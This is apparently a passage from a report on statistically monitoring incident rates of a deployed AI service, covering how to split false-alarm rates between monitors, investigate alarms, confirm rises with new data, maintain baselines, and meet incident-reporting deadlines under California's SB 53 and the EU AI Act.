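Running both monitors produces more false alarms unless they split the allowed false-alarm rate. If each gets half, its average run length has to double, which delays detection of the fivefold rise by only about a month. If only the Poisson monitor raises an alarm, the developer should look for clusters of incidents before any expensive response. The alarm may still be right, since the other monitor could be slower to detect the same rise.

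If the baseline rests on only four incidents, the conditional test is a better companion, though it still assumes that the cases are independent.

### After an alarm

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend writing down in advance how to respond to an alarm. For sparse incident counts, the developer should first check for duplicates, late reports, changes to the classifier and errors in the exposure. Someone should then read every recent case and look for a common cause, which is feasible when there are only five cases.

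Vaccine researchers treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reran its analysis under different assumptions whenever a result crossed the threshold. But *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* found that two-thirds of the 18 monitoring studies it reviewed did not report following up their signals with a more robust study.

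New data are the best way to confirm a rise, because the developer can choose the test before seeing them. If the true rate is still one case per 10 million conversations, the next 10 million have a 2% chance of producing four or more cases. If the rate has risen to five per 10 million, the chance is 73%. But waiting for that result could allow about five more cases of harm, so the developer should take easy, reversible precautions right away. At Microsoft, engineers resolved 15.2% of serious generative AI incidents by undoing a recent change, and Chen and colleagues found that incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner.

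If the change is real and lasting, or the developer changes the service in response, the old baseline no longer applies. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise checking regularly whether the baseline still fits, even without an alarm, and using recent data that did not trigger one. In incident monitoring, however, a slow rise in harm could be absorbed into the updated baseline, so the developer should keep the original as a fixed comparison.

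Some events call for an investigation without any statistical test. California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU AI Act allows ten days to report a death, whether or not the incident rate has risen.

A single event is also worth investigating because it can cast serious doubt on the developer's estimate of the incident rate, even though it can't show that the rate has changed. Suppose a developer believes its safeguards allow a certain catastrophe less than once in a billion conversations, and one happens within the first 50 million. If the belief were correct, the chance of that would be less than 5%. The investigation should establish how the event happened and whether the same route is still open, then search the old logs for similar cases. Any that turn up should be recorded under the dates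 when they happened.
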